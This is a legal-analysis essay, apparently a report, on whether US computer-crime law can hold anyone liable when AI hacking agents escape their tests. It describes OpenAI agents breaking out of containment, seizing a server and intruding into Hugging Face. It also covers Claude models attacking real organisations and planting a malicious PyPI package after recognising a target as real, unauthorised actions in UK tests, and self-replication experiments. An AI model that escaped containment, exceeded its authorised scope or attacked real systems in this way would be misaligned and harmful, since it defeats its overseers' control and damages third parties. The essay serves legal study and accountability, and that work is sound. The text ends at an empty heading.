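On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. On-call staff traced this to ExploitGym and to agents using the package server as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had found. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got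 out again a day later through a different flaw.

OpenAI therefore knew that its agents could attack the system that was supposed to contain them, and that they had already got past it. OpenAI concedes in its report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Other staff had seen the message board in May, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped its significance by early July. What each person knew could matter a great deal in a prosecution.

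There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. It made this public on 21 July and had stopped all use of the main model involved by 25 July.

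### Anthropic's three organisations

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed had reached real organisations, the earliest in April. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online without either company knowing. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

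In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its reasoning but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real machines downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. The model had reasoned early on that uploading the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

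An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation's application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The package is the closest of these to a worm, because it ran on machines the model had never chosen. But each machine downloaded it from PyPI, so it did not spread from one victim to the next. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of the incidents.

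Anthropic regards the incidents mainly as failures of the test setup. The comparison with OpenAI partly supports this, because Anthropic's models used an open connection and had false information about where they were, whereas OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. But Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real company, so the false information does not fully explain what happened. None of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic about the attacks, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them.

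### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave AI agents internet access and turned off the model developers' hacking filters. In ten of 122 runs with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). They created fake identities, targeted real software developers and tried to plant malicious code. The institute worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site involved, to remove what the agents had left there, and identified no real-world harm.

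At about the same time, OpenAI disclosed another incident in which a mistake by Irregular had connected its agents to the internet, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*.

Senator Mark Warner said on 11 June 2026 that the head of the National Security Agency had told him Mythos got into nearly every classified US government system in a test, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. No agency has publicly confirmed this. If it is true, the case differs from the others because the model was doing what its testers wanted, presumably with permission. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security and intelligence agency, issued a notice on 24 July about the risks and opportunities of AI agents, but it discussed the intrusion at Hugging Face, not one in Australia.

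### Whether any of this was AI-initiated replication

No known event outside a laboratory fully qualifies as AI-initiated replication. The table lists the main events. In the table, "Makers" includes whoever designed the test.

| Event | Who started it | Instruction | What the makers knew beforehand | What it entered | Did it copy itself? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan copying trials, 2025 | Researchers | Replicate yourself | Copying was the aim | A virtual machine it had credentials for | Yes, 11 of 32 systems | None outside the laboratory |
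| Fudan upgrade test, 2025 | Researchers | Keep running through an upgrade | They were testing for unasked copying | Another test machine | Yes | None outside the laboratory |
| Palisade, May 2026 | Researchers | Break in and replicate | Copying was the aim | Servers set up for the test | Qwen did; Claude and GPT installed Qwen | None outside the test |
| Worm prototype, June 2026 | Researchers | Spread through the network | Spreading was the aim | An isolated network of 33 machines | Yes | None outside the laboratory |
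| Competing coding agents, 2026 | Researchers | Convert a program to another language | Several agents shared the machine | The shared virtual machine | No, but they wrote self-replicating malware | Disabled accounts on the test machine |
| Household devices, October 2026 | Anthropic | Carry out replication tasks | Copying was the aim | Test devices | Stronger models, in simplified tests | None outside the laboratory |
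| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Solve hacking tasks | Agents had got past the controls before | Hugging Face, OpenAI's own systems and accounts elsewhere | None reported | Stolen credentials, code and private data |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Find a flag in a simulation | They did not know it was online | Three organisations' systems | No | Stolen credentials, exposed data, malicious code on 15 machines |
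| UK tests, 2026 | AI Security Institute | Complete hacking tests | They had allowed internet access | GitHub | None reported | None identified |

AI systems have broken into real networks unasked, and in tests they have copied themselves after a break-in. Case 2, which combines the two, is no longer far-fetched. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by August 2026 METR had recorded 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, including escapes from tests, faked results and actions that users had not wanted.

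In the real intrusions, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all told their agents to hack something, and had removed safeguards so that they would do it better. The company in Case 2 only wanted its software tested. This difference also matters to a prosecutor, because people who deliberately start a hacking agent have more reason to expect a break-in, even if they had a different target in mind.

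## Who counts as the offender when software acts

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face, prosecutors would know whom to charge. The CFAA's offences apply to "whoever" does a forbidden act, so an AI system could be the offender only if that word covers it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes Congress's general definition of the word for federal statutes, which covers individuals, corporations, partnerships and several other kinds of organisation, but not machines.

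The CFAA also has its own definition of "person", which ends with "legal or other entity". A prosecutor might argue that an AI system is an "other entity", but the argument is weak. Courts usually limit a catch-all phrase at the end of a list to things like the ones before it, and the other items in this list are human beings and their organisations, such as banks, universities and government bodies. Congress added the definition in 2001 along with the definition of loss, and section 1030 mostly uses "person" for victims.

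### Amazon v. Perplexity

A federal appeals court first applied the CFAA to an AI agent on 4 August 2026, in a civil dispute about shopping. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. Comet has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can shop on websites when the user asks. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon detect and block the Assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued under section 1030(a)(2), the offence of obtaining information, which can also support a civil claim if the loss reaches $5,000 in a year.

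The outcome depended on how the Assistant worked. Suppose a user asks it to find a kettle. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. The browser then sends Amazon another request from the user's computer. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges thought EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined in support of Perplexity, explained this most clearly.

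In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. She found that Amazon would probably win, though Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that she considered the question close. Customers had let the Assistant into their password-protected accounts without Amazon's permission. The Ninth Circuit had accepted similar reasoning in 2016 in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this decision lets a website shut out another company even if the website's users have willingly shared their passwords with that company.

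Perplexity appealed, and three judges heard the case in June. One, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers. Another, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" Stockopedia carried a report of both remarks.

The judges overturned the injunction. Judge Milan Smith began the opinion with *Van Buren*'s definition of access as entering a computer system or a part of one. The Assistant, Perplexity or the user could have been the one that entered Amazon's system.

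Smith ruled out the Assistant as the offender because the CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the passage, which relies on a dictionary and a statutory definition of "whoever". The statutory definition is an odd choice because it comes from the federal firearms chapter, but the general definition leads to the same result. That left no need to answer Hinderaker's question about intent, as EFF pointed out after the ruling.

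Smith thought Perplexity had not entered Amazon's computers either, because its servers didn't communicate with Amazon's. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not "by themselves" amount to entry. *Power Ventures* was mainly about authorization, and the judges in that case had assumed without much analysis that the defendant gained access. Smith therefore concluded that it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant".

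Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case like this one, because "access" must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. He worried that Amazon's reading could make shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

Amazon's claim under California's section 502 failed for the same reason. That statute defines access more broadly and also covers someone who causes a computer to be accessed, but Smith held that it still focuses on the person who does so.

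The weakest step in this reasoning is the inference that because the user accesses the site, Perplexity does not. Both can access it at once, and Perplexity's servers were controlling how the site was navigated. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that an industry association argued the judges had failed to credit evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. Law professor Eric Goldman, who commented on the decision alongside McCarthy, compared it with a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against a company that supplied ticket-buying software to brokers. He suspects that a supplier becomes the relevant actor once it does enough for its users, but nobody yet knows how much it must do.

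On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Yona, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

### A break-in that no user asked for

The decision is a limited precedent for AI agents that hack. The judges had only to predict whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they didn't decide whether the access was unauthorised, or whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself be the one gaining access. They could also easily identify a person who had initiated the access, since the Assistant acted only when a user gave it a task.

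Shumaker's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026) lists facts that might change the result, including the provider's own servers connecting directly to the other company's, the agent acting without a specific instruction from a user, and the agent getting around technical restrictions. Case 2, in which a company's agent breaks into another firm's server over a weekend, could involve all three. The company runs the agent itself, so there is no customer between it and the victim. No one in Case 2 has an account on the server either, whereas Amazon's shoppers were entitled to use theirs.

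The decision therefore gives the company in Case 2 little help on the question of access. If software is only a tool, the person or company running it would naturally be seen as the one entering the server. But a defence lawyer could use the same ruling to argue that when nobody directs a tool, nobody has gained access. If a robot lawnmower rolls through a gap in the hedge while its owner is asleep, few people would say that the owner had entered the neighbour's garden. *Morris* doesn't settle this, because the defendant had built his worm to get into other people's machines.

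Courts would probably prefer to call the company's entry "access" and then ask whether it was intentional. Otherwise, a company could be exempt from the access offences because its software was unpredictable. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general consensus that the intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents probably did not violate the CFAA, partly because it requires intentional access and partly because no human decided to break in. Neither reason requires treating the AI as the offender.

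### Acting through someone else

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get someone else to carry out their crimes. In 1840 an English court considered the case of Catherine Michael, who gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and put it on the mantelpiece. A few days later the nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. Michael was guilty of murder. The boy was an innocent agent, meaning someone who carries out the act without the guilty state of mind, and the law treated his act as hers even though the poison had reached the baby in a way she hadn't planned.

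American federal law has a general rule to the same effect in 18 U.S.C. section 2(b). It punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" if the act would be a federal offence had that person or another performed it directly. The note that accompanied the provision in 1948 refers to crimes committed through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". The word "instrumentality" avoids any argument about whether software can be an agent in the legal sense.

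This settles Case 1, in which a man ordered an AI agent to spread from server to server. Had he typed the commands himself, he would have been guilty of intentional access without authorization, and of intentionally causing damage, because he meant to alter other people's systems and use up their processing power. He is still guilty if the agent chose the forty machines and worked out how to enter each one. A prosecutor may not need section 2(b), because under the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the man gained access himself, with an AI as his tool.

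A more capable agent doesn't give the man who ordered the break-in a defence either. One of the copies might write in its reasoning that the break-in is illegal and go ahead anyway. A human helper who did this would no longer be innocent and could be convicted too, but the man would still be guilty. The copy can't take the blame in his place, because its written reasoning doesn't make it a person.

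Case 2 is different because of the word "willfully". In *United States v. Gabriel* (1997), the Second Circuit read section 2(b) as requiring both the mental state for the underlying offence and an intention to cause the act. The company's engineer helped to cause the break-in, since it wouldn't have happened if she hadn't started the agent, but she intended to test her own company's software. Section 2(b) can attribute the agent's act only to a person who intended that act.

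The neighbouring provision, section 2(a), punishes people who aid or abet a federal offence. It also doesn't cover the engineer in Case 2, because someone else must have committed the offence, and the only other candidate is the agent. If the agent isn't a person, it can't have committed a crime for the engineer to aid.

Mejia (2025) argues in *Persona Ex Machina* that the more autonomous a machine is, the less anyone can attribute its actions to its owners and users. The two cases suggest that autonomy doesn't always make this difference. The man in Case 1 is guilty however autonomous the agent is, because he asked for the result. Autonomy matters when the person asked for something else and the agent chose a crime as the means.

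### How a company becomes a criminal

"Whoever" also includes companies, so a prosecutor in Case 2 may prefer to charge the company instead of an engineer. Until the early twentieth century, it was doubtful whether a company could commit a crime that required intent. The Supreme Court resolved the main doubt in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had given sugar shippers secret discounts, which a 1903 statute prohibited. The statute treated an employee's act as the railroad's own, and the railroad argued that this was unconstitutional because it punished innocent shareholders. The justices upheld the conviction and a fine of $108,000, reasoning that companies did most of the country's business and that exempting them from punishment would remove the only effective way to control such abuses.

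Federal courts have since applied the rule far beyond railroads. A company is guilty if an employee or other agent commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The employee need not be senior, whereas Article 12(1) of the Budapest Convention requires someone in a leading position. A company can be guilty even if its policy forbade the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Oregon threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local tourism association, although his superiors had told him not to join the boycott. The Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's conviction.

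The company in Case 2 could therefore have been guilty if its engineer had broken into the other firm's server to finish the tests, even if its handbook prohibited hacking. But the rule attributes a person's crime to the company, and neither the engineer nor anyone else committed one.

A prosecutor might respond that the company knew more than any one employee did. Perhaps a researcher had seen the agent attack servers in an earlier test, an administrator knew that the test machine was online, and the engineer knew that the agent would run all weekend. The best-known authority for adding their knowledge together is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, and the bank had not reported 31 that a customer made by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee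 knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit approved that instruction and upheld the convictions.

The court worried that large organisations, which divide up information, could otherwise escape liability by keeping each employee ignorant. The objection is that the doctrine can make a company guilty when everyone in it was innocent. In 2010 the District of Columbia Circuit rejected a similar jury instruction in a civil fraud case against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation. It was unwilling to combine what different employees innocently knew to find that the company knew its claims were false.

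Even a court that accepted the doctrine might not be able to convict in Case 2. The Bank of New England's offence was its own failure to file reports it had a duty to file. The CFAA access offences instead require someone to enter a computer intentionally. Three employees' combined knowledge might amount to awareness that a break-in was likely, but combining it doesn't create an intention that nobody had.

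### Could the AI be the employee?

The company would be liable for the hacking if the AI agent counted as its employee. The agent was working for the company's benefit, on a task and over a weekend that the company had assigned. Under *Hilton Hotels*, the company could not escape liability by arguing that its instructions prohibited hacking.

But agency law is about relationships between persons. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and adds that a program doesn't become an agent by malfunctioning in an unexpected way. The word "agent" in "AI agent" is a technical label with no legal effect.

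A second obstacle is the mental state a crime requires. When a company is liable for an employee's crime, a court attributes both the employee's act and mental state to the company. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system can perform the forbidden act, such as accessing a protected computer, but can't have a guilty mind, so a court could attribute only the act to the company. A court could avoid this problem by inferring intent from what the agent did and wrote. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company and kept attacking, which would be powerful evidence of intent in a human employee. But to infer intent this way, a court would have to decide that an AI's written reasoning reveals a mental state in the legal sense, a question the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* avoided.

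In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the American law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposed a way around the first obstacle. A company would be liable for an algorithm that it controls and uses for its own benefit, as it is for an employee. The company in Case 2 would easily meet that test. The proposal is sensible as policy, since companies already replace employees with software and their liability shouldn't shrink as a result. But it isn't current law, and a criminal court would also have to reconcile this new theory of attribution with the rule of lenity.

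Prosecutors faced a similar choice after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Mukherjee and Chang cite the decision not to charge Uber, for which prosecutors said they saw no basis for criminal liability. Prosecutors did charge the safety driver behind the wheel, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang see a risk that liability will fall on the nearest human, regardless of how much control that person had. The driver at least had the job of watching the road, but in Case 2 there may have been no one on duty.

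### The AI as defendant

Some legal scholars have considered charging the AI system itself. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law professor, set out three models of criminal liability in a 2010 article.

Under his first model (Case 1), the AI is an innocent agent and the person who programmed or used it is the offender.

The second model covers people who didn't plan the crime but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of what they did. Hallevy imagines an automatic pilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the program treats him as a threat and kills him. If the programmers were careless, Hallevy would hold them liable only for an offence that requires negligence. If they had set out to commit a different crime through the program, he would also hold them responsible for the killing as though they had intended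 it.

The second half of this model would help prosecute someone who sent an AI to rob one bank if it also robbed a second. It doesn't help in Case 2, because testing one's own software isn't a crime. The first half doesn't help either, because negligently gaining access isn't an offence under the CFAA.

Hallevy's third model makes the AI directly liable. He argues that criminal law requires only an act and a mental element, and that a machine can have both. For him, knowledge means receiving and understanding information about the world, and intent means acting towards a goal. He also adapts human punishments to software, treating deletion as the equivalent of the death penalty and a fixed period out of service as the equivalent of prison.

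In 2014 an art group gave a program $100 in bitcoin each week to buy random items from an illegal online market and have them posted to a gallery in St Gallen, Switzerland. Its purchases included ten ecstasy pills. In January 2015 the authorities seized the computer and the purchases, but they later returned everything except the pills and charged nobody. The artists were the obvious people to consider charging, since they had chosen the market and the budget, but prosecutors excused them because the exhibition was art.

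Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examined direct liability more sceptically in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focused on what they call "Hard AI Crime", in which an AI causes a criminal sort of harm and nobody can identify a person who is criminally responsible. Case 2 may well be an example. They don't think punishing an AI is incoherent. Courts already convict companies, which have no minds of their own either, by attributing their employees' mental states to them. Legislatures could do something similar for AI systems, or create strict liability offences for them. A conviction might also acknowledge the wrong done to the victim.

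Even so, Abbott and Sarch conclude that the law shouldn't punish AI. Doing so would require radical legal changes, and treating AI systems as offenders might encourage people to give them rights as well. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, possibly with wider civil liability.

Punishing the AI system itself also raises practical problems. A convicted company pays a fine from its own property. An AI system normally owns nothing, so its developer or operator would pay, and a court that wants that result can fine them directly. Deleting the system would also cost its owner money, perhaps a great deal, but arguing for deletion on that basis is arguing for punishing the owner.

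Deterrence is doubtful too. Fear of prison may stop a person from committing a crime, but nobody has shown that a criminal penalty would have the same effect on an AI model. The penalty could even backfire. If hacking were punished by deletion, a model like those that tried to copy themselves elsewhere in the experiments by Meinke and colleagues would have a reason to copy itself before the trial.

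Copying also makes it hard to say who the defendant is. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been running on the same weights. A court would have to choose between ending those runs, which were over within days anyway, and deleting a model that other people were using for ordinary work. In Case 4, where copies are running on hijacked servers in unknown places, the court couldn't carry out either sentence.

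The most serious objection to treating an AI system as the offender is that the humans responsible might benefit. A company could blame a break-in on its AI system, accept the system's deletion and release the next version. With the system convicted, prosecutors might have less reason to find out who ignored the warnings. Some legislators want to rule the idea out in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) quotes an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood".

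Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the AI's behaviour without putting the AI on trial. Courts would use its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care, then trace responsibility to the people behind it. The safety features are good evidence because people chose them, but the AI's goals are much less reliable evidence of anyone's intent. In Case 2, the logs might show beyond doubt that the agent was trying to get into the other firm's server, but they wouldn't show that anyone at the company wanted it to.

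## Whether anyone had the required intent

A prosecutor in Case 2 would have good evidence of how the agent broke into another firm's server over the weekend and set up a copy of itself there. Even if the court accepts that the people running the agent accessed that server, the prosecutor still has to prove the mental element of an offence, and the engineer only wanted to test her own company's software when she started the agent on Friday evening.

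### Obtaining information

Section 1030(a)(2) is in most respects the easiest of the offences to prove, because it requires no damage. The agent would have had to read something on the server, even if only the amount of free disk space, before it could install a copy. The server was a protected computer, and the company had no permission to access it. But the prosecutor must also show that someone accessed it "intentionally".

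The engineer did intend the agent to access one computer, her own company's. A prosecutor might argue that this is enough, because "intentionally" appears next to "accesses" and the statute gives no separate mental state for the lack of permission. That argument has some force against a person who deliberately opens another firm's server, wrongly believing that her login covers it, but very little against an engineer who never meant to reach the server at all. When the Senate Judiciary Committee put "intentionally" into the statute in 1986, its report explained that the conduct or result had to be the person's "conscious objective", and the break-in was nobody's objective.

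The programmer mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, suggests that someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still has the required intent. Criminal law has a similar rule, called transferred intent, under which a man who shoots at one person and kills another is guilty of murder. But only a guilty intent can transfer. If a man fires at a target on a shooting range and the bullet goes through the fence and hits a passer-by, he may have been careless, but he didn't intend to shoot anyone. Similarly, the engineer aimed her agent at software that her company was entitled to attack, and OpenAI's staff told their agents to hack test systems. The rule would help prosecutors if an engineer sent her agent to break into one competitor's systems and it broke into another's.

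The Justice Department's charging policy is a further obstacle to prosecution. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the rule that prosecutors must be able to show that a defendant was "aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorised. The policy does not excuse ignorance of the law. An engineer who watches her agent enter another firm's server knows the relevant facts, even if she thinks the entry is legal because the firm hadn't updated its software.

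The defendant must have known those facts "at the time of the defendant's conduct", which makes Case 2 particularly difficult. The engineer's conduct was starting the agent on Friday, when it had not yet entered anyone's server, so there was no unauthorised access for her to know about. She had gone home by the time the agent gained unauthorised access. The policy binds prosecutors, not courts, but Kerr reads most of these statutes as requiring knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and a judge who agreed with him would reach the same result.

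### Sending a program that causes damage

Offence (a)(5)(A) avoids the argument about access because it covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of a program or command and thereby intentionally causes unauthorised damage. The engineer didn't know that the agent would send its weights to another firm, but she did knowingly send the command that started it. The court in *Sullivan* accepted a long chain of events between the programmer's actions at his desk and what reached the handheld computers months later. A prosecutor could therefore make a reasonable case that the engineer knowingly caused a transmission.

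It would be much harder to prove that she intended the damage. The agent did damage the server by changing its software and taking over its processors, but the government has to show that someone intended to impair a computer without permission. The engineer may well have expected the agent to crash her own company's software, because testing software for flaws often crashes it, but the company is allowed to crash its own software. There was never much doubt about Sullivan's intent, because he had hidden malicious code in his employer's program.

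### Whether recklessness is enough

In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, see more promise in offence (a)(5)(B), which covers recklessly causing damage. They think a prosecutor could argue that a company recklessly disregarded a known risk if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately turned off the model's safeguards and left it some connection to the internet.

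This is a plausible account of recklessness, and OpenAI's history makes it stronger. By 5 July, its responders knew that agents had taken control of the server between them and the internet. The company restarted its hacking tests two days later. Anyone who approved the restart with that knowledge was aware of a serious risk that the agents would get out again.

Whether the risk was also unjustified is debatable. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* finds no sign of criminal recklessness, because developers normally remove a model's safeguards to measure how dangerous it is, and OpenAI tried to contain its agents. The article compares the test to a crash test in which engineers take the brakes off a car to learn what happens. But it appeared shortly after OpenAI's first announcement, and the comparison suits a first test better than one that the company restarted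 after a breach. The breach had shown that containment could fail, so the company would need to justify running the test again without safeguards.

A finding that the company was reckless would not be enough to convict it under (B). Under the wording that Cohen and colleagues quote, the person must first have intentionally accessed the computer without authorization, and "recklessly" describes only how the person causes the damage. If recklessness were enough for both the access and the damage, the word "intentionally" would have no effect. Their argument covers recklessness but not intentional access.

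Someone can recklessly cause harm without having the intent a crime requires. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports a comparison by Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti. He said that someone who owns a tiger and doesn't lock the cage is responsible for what it does, even if they never wanted it to hurt anyone. Most people would agree, and a civil court probably would too. But suppose the only relevant crime was intentionally entering a neighbour's garden and recklessly injuring someone there. The tiger's owner would not have committed that crime, despite being reckless about the injury, because they never entered the garden.

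So (B) is mainly a risk for people who order a break-in. If a man tells an agent to get into a hospital's network and look around without touching anything, and the agent crashes the booking system, he intended the access and may well have been reckless about the crash.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk assessment can be a defence to a charge of recklessness. This is sensible advice, but the record could also hurt the company. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a memo listing the ways an agent might escape proves that its readers were aware. The memo helps the company only if the precautions in it were reasonable and people took them.

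### Damage without any intent to cause it

Offence (a)(5)(C) might seem the natural charge for an accident because it requires damage and loss but no mental state about either. The prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company foresaw harm to the other firm's server. The agent caused damage when it installed itself, and the other firm would suffer a loss as soon as its staff spent time investigating.

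But (C) requires the same intentional access as (B), and that access is the only element that makes the defendant blameworthy. In *Sablan*, Judge Hug upheld strict liability for damage because anyone who deliberately breaks into a computer has already done something wrong. The engineer in Case 2 has done nothing comparable. If a court weakened the access requirement to cover her, a person could violate (C) by running an ordinary software test that went wrong, and the constitutional objection that Hug rejected would be much stronger.

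Charging an attempt wouldn't help either. Attempting a crime means trying to commit it, so a prosecutor usually needs more proof of intent for an attempt than for the completed offence.

### How this differs from the Morris worm

On 3 August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA. "How is this different from the Morris Worm?" he wrote, pointing out that the worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab.

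The two events do have a lot in common. Morris wanted to show how weak network security was, and OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack it. Neither wanted to harm the organisations that suffered. Both took precautions that failed, and both lost control of what they had started. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face intrusion the "most consequential hack" since Morris's.

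But Morris released his worm onto the internet on purpose, and it entered computers where he had no account, as he had designed it to. He misjudged how fast it would multiply once inside. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, escaped from a network that was supposed to contain them, and entering other people's computers was itself what went wrong.

Morris intended the access but was mistaken about the damage. That mistake was no defence under the CFAA's 1986 provision and would be no defence to (C) today. A company that never intended the access has a defence to (a)(2), (B) and (C), however much damage followed. A reader who replied to Schneier wrote that prosecutors had been able to prove Morris's intent, which is right about the access but not about the damage.

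Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Morris*, because the worm caused damage "without further direction from its creator". But the worm needed no further direction because Morris designed it to break into other computers. The case would be a much better precedent for Case 2 if he had written a program to measure traffic inside Cornell and it had unexpectedly broken into NASA's computers.

OpenAI arguably deserves more blame than Morris did. He was a student working alone who tried to get a warning out within hours, while OpenAI had security staff, monitoring tools and two months of warning signs. But the access offences depend on whether someone meant to gain access, and a company can be very careless without intending to gain access.

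### Practical certainty

Under the Model Penal Code, someone who acts while practically certain that a result will follow causes it knowingly. American courts have traditionally counted this as a form of intent, even if the person didn't want the result. If "intentionally" in the CFAA includes this kind of knowledge, a prosecutor in Case 2 wouldn't have to show that anyone wanted the break-in.

Suppose the engineer knows that the agent broke into the same server through the same flaw on each of the last three weekends, and on Friday she starts it again with the same task, tools and open connection. Even if she sincerely wishes it would leave the other firm alone, a jury could find that she was practically certain it wouldn't, and few people would think the verdict unfair. She would also know the facts that the Justice Department's policy requires her to know.

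Strong evidence of intent is rare. Ryan Calo, a law professor and co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He said the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. That is a demanding test, closer to what the Code calls knowledge than to recklessness. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security company founder, said in *Excuses like 'AI did it' don't exist* (Lyons, 2026) that agents doing security tests "almost certainly will" go rogue under some conditions. A prosecutor might quote him, but would need to show that the defendant believed this about the run in question.

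The known rates are too low to make an engineer practically certain that any one run will lead to unauthorised action. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed reached real organisations, or about one in 23,500. In the UK government tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. Starting one run at those odds is still a risk, perhaps an outrageous one.

A prosecutor could argue that a company that starts many runs is practically certain that some agent will act without permission, even if it can't say which one or against whom. If each run has an 8 per cent chance of unauthorised action and the runs are independent, the chance of unauthorised action in at least one of 50 runs is about 98 per cent. But the same reasoning would make many workplace injuries intentional. A firm that digs enough tunnels can be practically certain that some of its workers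 will be hurt, yet courts don't treat those injuries as intentional. They ask whether the firm took proper precautions, which is a question about recklessness or negligence.

The statute's history raises a bigger difficulty, because Congress chose "intentionally" over "knowingly" in 1986 to set a more demanding standard. If practical certainty is only a kind of knowledge, Congress may have decided that it was not enough. The phrase "conscious objective" in the committee's report suggests that Congress did. No court has had to decide the point for an AI agent, and a judge might well be reluctant to acquit the engineer who restarted her agent after three break-ins.

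Mortoray sets a much lower standard, arguing that the intrusions were a foreseeable result of deliberate design choices and that this establishes criminal intent. Foreseeability can be evidence of intent, but it isn't a substitute for intent. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. Jurors may still infer that intent from the evidence, but in the real cases the evidence would also include the instructions and barriers meant to contain the agents.

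### Vague instructions and willful blindness

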